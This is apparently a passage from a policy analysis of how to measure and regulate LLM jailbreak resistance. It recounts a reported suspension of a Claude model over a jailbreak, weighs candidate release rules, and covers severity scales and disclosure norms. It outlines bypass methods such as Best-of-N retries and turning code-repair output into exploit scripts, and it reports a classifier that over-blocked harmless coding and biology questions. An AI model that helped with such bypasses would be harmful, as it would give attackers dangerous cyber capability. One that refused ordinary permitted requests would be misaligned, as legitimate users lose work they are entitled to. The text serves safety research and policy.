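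In both cards, Anthropic also states that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. The strength of that statement depends on how many attempts Anthropic and its outside testers made, how much they knew about the safeguards and how long they had. It also doesn't rule out less severe jailbreaks.

When a product switches between models, testers should record which model gave each harmful reply. A success rate for the whole product is still useful, but it doesn't show whether to retrain the main model, replace the fallback model or change the rule for switching between them. According to paddo, every successful attack in some of Anthropic's own tests on Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model, to which the safeguards pass suspicious requests.

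Anthropic's newest release is again one model with two sets of safeguards (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The company could therefore publish a curve for each version showing how the jailbreak success rate changes with repeated attempts.

Customers can't use these cards to tell whether Astra or Fable better resists repeated attacks, because each company chooses its own requests, attackers and graders. OpenAI warns that even its own scores from different cards are generally not directly comparable, since its policies, data and graders change. FAR.AI's leaderboard uses the same attacks on every company's models, but those attacks are fixed in advance, so there is still no common public test of how well these models resist an attacker who adapts.

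## How much jailbreak resistance should be required before release?

Developers and governments can use a good test to estimate how hard a model is to break, but someone still has to decide how much resistance is enough. Governments had no agreed standard when the United States restricted a leading model in June 2026 over a reported jailbreak.

### The Fable 5 suspension

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

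On the evening of 12 June, the government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, the government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model.

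The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *A warning from Amazon* (Nolan, 2026) cites media reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to senior officials, who were also worried about unauthorised Chinese access. The administration described its source as a "highly credible trusted partner".

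The government had reason to worry. Mythos 5 was far better at developing exploits than the models already on sale, and only safeguards kept Fable 5's users from accessing those skills. An official who hears about a jailbreak can't immediately know how broadly it works. CNAS reports that the government acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it complained that the government had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The demonstration that Anthropic reviewed had turned up a few minor, previously known flaws, and other public models could find them without a bypass.

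After a longer review, Anthropic reported that every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. This is good evidence that the Amazon team got nothing dangerous, but weaker evidence about the method, because finding flaws that every model can find doesn't show what Fable 5 would have found in harder code.

Katie Moussouris, a security expert who created Microsoft's first bug bounties, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and concluded that it did not describe a jailbreak. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it when asked. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. She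 argues that defenders do this work every day and that a developer can't block it without making the model worse at defence.

Moussouris told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, though Moussouris said her colleagues had not yet read the report. CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner questioned whether the administration's hostility to Anthropic had influenced the decision. The administration and Anthropic had clashed in February over military use of Claude, but Warner's comment offered no evidence that hostility had influenced the decision.

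Part of the disagreement comes from how Anthropic sets its filters. It blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that it is more likely to catch harmful ones, and calls this a safety margin. Fable 5 had a larger margin than any earlier Claude model. Someone who gets an answer to a request within the margin has bypassed the filter, as the Amazon researchers did, but may have received only the ordinary help that Moussouris described.

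The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

The new classifier also blocked more harmless coding and debugging requests, passing them to the older Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints within days about restricted coding and blocked questions on basic biology. If Anthropic's account of the finding is right, the fix inconvenienced honest programmers while taking very little capability away from attackers.

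### No jailbreak at all

The strictest rule would forbid the release of any model with a known jailbreak. Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases if applied to every company. Later results support this. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single attempt would break the safeguards against chemical misuse at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The rule would have blocked the release of both models.

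There is a case for requiring that no jailbreak succeed where one correct answer could contribute to mass death. But testers can show only that a model fails this requirement, not that it meets it, because the next attempt might succeed however many have failed.

The rule would also reward developers for prohibiting less. If Anthropic had allowed Fable 5 to repair insecure code from the start, the Amazon researchers would have received the same answers without breaking any safeguard. To stop companies from passing this way, the government itself would have to list what help is forbidden. It would also need outside testers, because a company that could lose its product over any jailbreak it found would have little reason to look for one.

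### No universal jailbreak after a stated effort

A more forgiving rule would block a release only if testers found a universal jailbreak within a set amount of work, such as 1,000 expert hours. By Anthropic's account, Fable 5 would have passed, because the company's staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations had together spent thousands of hours testing it before launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

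The result depends heavily on what counts as universal. According to CNAS, Fable 5's model card reports that the UK institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic evidently did not consider it universal. FAR.AI uses a fixed threshold, under which a jailbreak must work on 75% of the requests in one domain. A company that chooses its own definition can pass a model that would fail under another, so the rule needs a published threshold and a list of requests that the company didn't write.

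A developer could also inflate the number of hours by hiring weak testers. In one of Anthropic's earlier classifier systems, outside experts found universal jailbreaks that bounty hunters had missed. A developer could also keep patching whatever the testers found, as OpenAI did before GPT-5.6 launched, until the testers ran out of time. A stricter rule would restart the count of hours after each significant change, though this could delay a release by months.

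Even then, the rule would allow a narrow jailbreak with terrible results, such as one that worked for a single weapon and nothing else.

### A minimum cost to the attacker

If safeguards mainly delay and discourage attackers, a regulator could require that breaking a model cost at least a set amount. That amount could depend on the danger, and be much higher for help with a biological weapon than for help with a phishing email. FAR.AI's estimates of the cost range from $58 for Grok 4.5 to more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5, which shows that testers can at least separate weak safeguards from strong ones this way.

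However, a price in dollars is easy to manipulate. A company could double its measured security by doubling its fees, without making its model any harder to jailbreak. Counting queries and expert hours separately would prevent this.

The regulator would also have to decide whose labour to include in the cost of an attack. The UK institute's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers used about $330 worth of queries, but the researchers had spent months developing it. The system would fail almost any reasonable threshold if only the queries counted, but would probably pass most if the researchers' salaries counted too. The cost also drops sharply once someone posts a working prompt, so the estimate made at release needs regular rechecking, along with some measure of how fast the developer blocks shared attacks.

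### Attacks that other companies already block

Under FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, each company should match the security its competitors have already achieved, so no one has to decide how much security is enough. Timm and colleagues require safeguards that stop every known or easily discovered version of a set of public jailbreak techniques from reliably getting usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

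The standard calls for defences that are publicly described and already in use at more than one leading developer, so a company can't easily claim that the standard is impossible to meet. Timm and colleagues recommend independent filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring of the model's reasoning and internal signals. They present the standard as a minimum, so a model that passes may still be insecure. A model that fails has weaknesses that better engineering would have prevented.

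The test is the automated search that produced FAR.AI's prices, so it is repeatable and fairly cheap to run on every company's models. A developer could try to pass by training against the listed techniques. FAR.AI makes this harder by combining the techniques at random and by rewriting public prompts, since companies tend to patch the exact versions in circulation. But a filter might still learn to recognise the listed techniques without getting much better at stopping new ones. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data.

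A developer could also pass by blocking every question about chemistry or security. A release rule could prevent this by also measuring how well models answer harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), an index launched on 1 December, measures this and tests refusals under common attack techniques.

The standard counts only universal jailbreaks, a gap that matters especially for simple, scalable attacks. Best-of-N doesn't produce universal jailbreaks, so someone who keeps trying could still jailbreak a model that meets the standard. The first version also leaves out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, and it tests models in chat rather than as agents. Timm and colleagues plan to revise the standard as attacks and defences improve. But if every company neglected the same weakness, a standard based on what competitors do would not require any of them to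 fix it.

### How the rules would have worked in July 2026

The table applies the four rules to the models on FAR.AI's leaderboard. The second row uses expert testing for the Claude and GPT models and FAR.AI's search for the other two. The third row compares FAR.AI's average price for finding a universal jailbreak with an assumed minimum of $500.

| Rule | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
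|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak at all | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| No universal jailbreak found | Passes, by Anthropic's account | Fails, at least before the fixes | Fails | Fails |
| Costs at least $500 to break | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Resists known attacks | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |

The last two rows agree partly because they rely on the same search. GPT-5.6 Sol passes both but fails the second rule, which shows why that search is not enough for a very capable model. A sensible rule would therefore exempt models that can't give an attacker much help, require FAR.AI's kind of test for any hosted model with dangerous abilities, and also require a search by outside experts for the most capable ones.

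None of the four rules suits open-weight models, because people who download one can train away its refusals. A regulator would instead have to judge whether the model is safe enough to release without them.

### What governments require now

State laws leave the level of jailbreak resistance to developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and incident reports within 15 days, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), by the payments news site The Paypers. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

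An Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). None of these duties requires a minimum score on a jailbreak test, but they could make a weak promise easier to see, because outsiders can compare a published framework with their own test results. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, argues that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

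*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed a voluntary testing framework in August. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House decided not to publish it. Secrecy may make the tests harder to game, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the government treats companies equally. The framework covers what models can do rather than how well their safeguards hold.

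Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases if the law sets out a transparent and fair process. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a standing process to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and judge its severity before the government chooses a response. In the Fable 5 case, the comparison with other models came after the shutdown.

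### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

Officials and companies could settle such disputes faster if they agreed on how to describe a jailbreak. When it redeployed Fable 5, Anthropic proposed a common severity scale, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft from early July, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, scores four things:

1. **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
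2. **Breadth:** how many kinds of target or attack the same technique works for.
3. **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
4. **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the result if the formula understates the danger, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets CJS-0 regardless of its other scores.

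Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone knew of it would have been severe. The same jailbreak today would rate CJS-0, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

By this logic, the Amazon finding would also rate CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that every model it tested could do the same. This is a reasonable way to measure what one jailbreak adds, but it lowers the severity rating of a company's jailbreaks whenever a poorly guarded competitor catches up, even if the total danger to the public has grown. The rating also depends heavily on which models are used for comparison, and a developer that grades its own product has an interest in choosing capable ones.

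Adding the scores can hide important differences. A secret technique that gives experts a powerful new weapon scores zero for discoverability, so it could get the same total as a moderately harmful trick that anyone can copy. Reviewers can reduce this problem by raising a level, if they are willing to.

CNAS proposes four measures, three of which resemble Anthropic's. The fourth, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task by an AI agent. This is useful because a cyberattack usually takes many steps. CNAS would also tie the response to the rating, with responses that could range from a patch to identity checks or a complete shutdown.

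The industry has not yet settled on a standard. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 10 November 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS, the usual severity score for software flaws. The proposed system grades capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, much as Anthropic's draft does.

Experience with software suggests that a severity score won't be enough to decide how to respond to a jailbreak. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) draws on three systems for assessing software flaws. CVSS scores a flaw's severity, EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it, and SSVC helps an organisation choose its response. A jailbreak rating would similarly need a separate rule for when to patch a model and when to withdraw it.

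### Should researchers publish their attacks?

Release rules depend on people finding and reporting jailbreaks, but a published attack also helps criminals. Hughes and colleagues warned other developers about Best-of-N and then released their code. Publication did little harm in their case, because a competent programmer could rebuild the attack from a short description. It let other teams repeat the experiment on new models, compare the attack with others and test defences against it. Without that work, researchers would know much less about how well safeguards withstand repeated attempts.

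Later teams have held more back. The UK institute described the principle of its attack on deployed classifiers but withheld the code and some details. Hagendorff and colleagues kept the instructions for their attacker models private. FAR.AI published only shortened examples of harmful replies and sent the full versions to the affected providers.

Withholding an attack's details protects the public most when even an expert needs weeks to work them out, as with the UK institute's attack. Publishing finished prompts is even riskier because using one takes no skill, as the recycled prompt that broke DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed.

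Secrecy also keeps outsiders from reproducing and checking a result, and a company may feel less pressure to fix a flaw that customers don't know about. Researchers can reduce both problems by publishing an outline of the method and its success rates, and giving the code and prompts to developers and trusted testers. Withholding the code would do little to prevent misuse of an attack as simple as Best-of-N.

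Private reporting works only if companies respond. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, which Gleave co-wrote, finds that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers, but even FAR.AI finds that companies dispute the severity of its reports and set their own timetables for fixes. Anthropic has since opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 and promised round-the-clock monitoring of its main reporting channels.

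Software researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. A similar deadline could work for hosted models, where the developer can update a filter for everyone at once. It would help much less with open-weight models that people have already downloaded.
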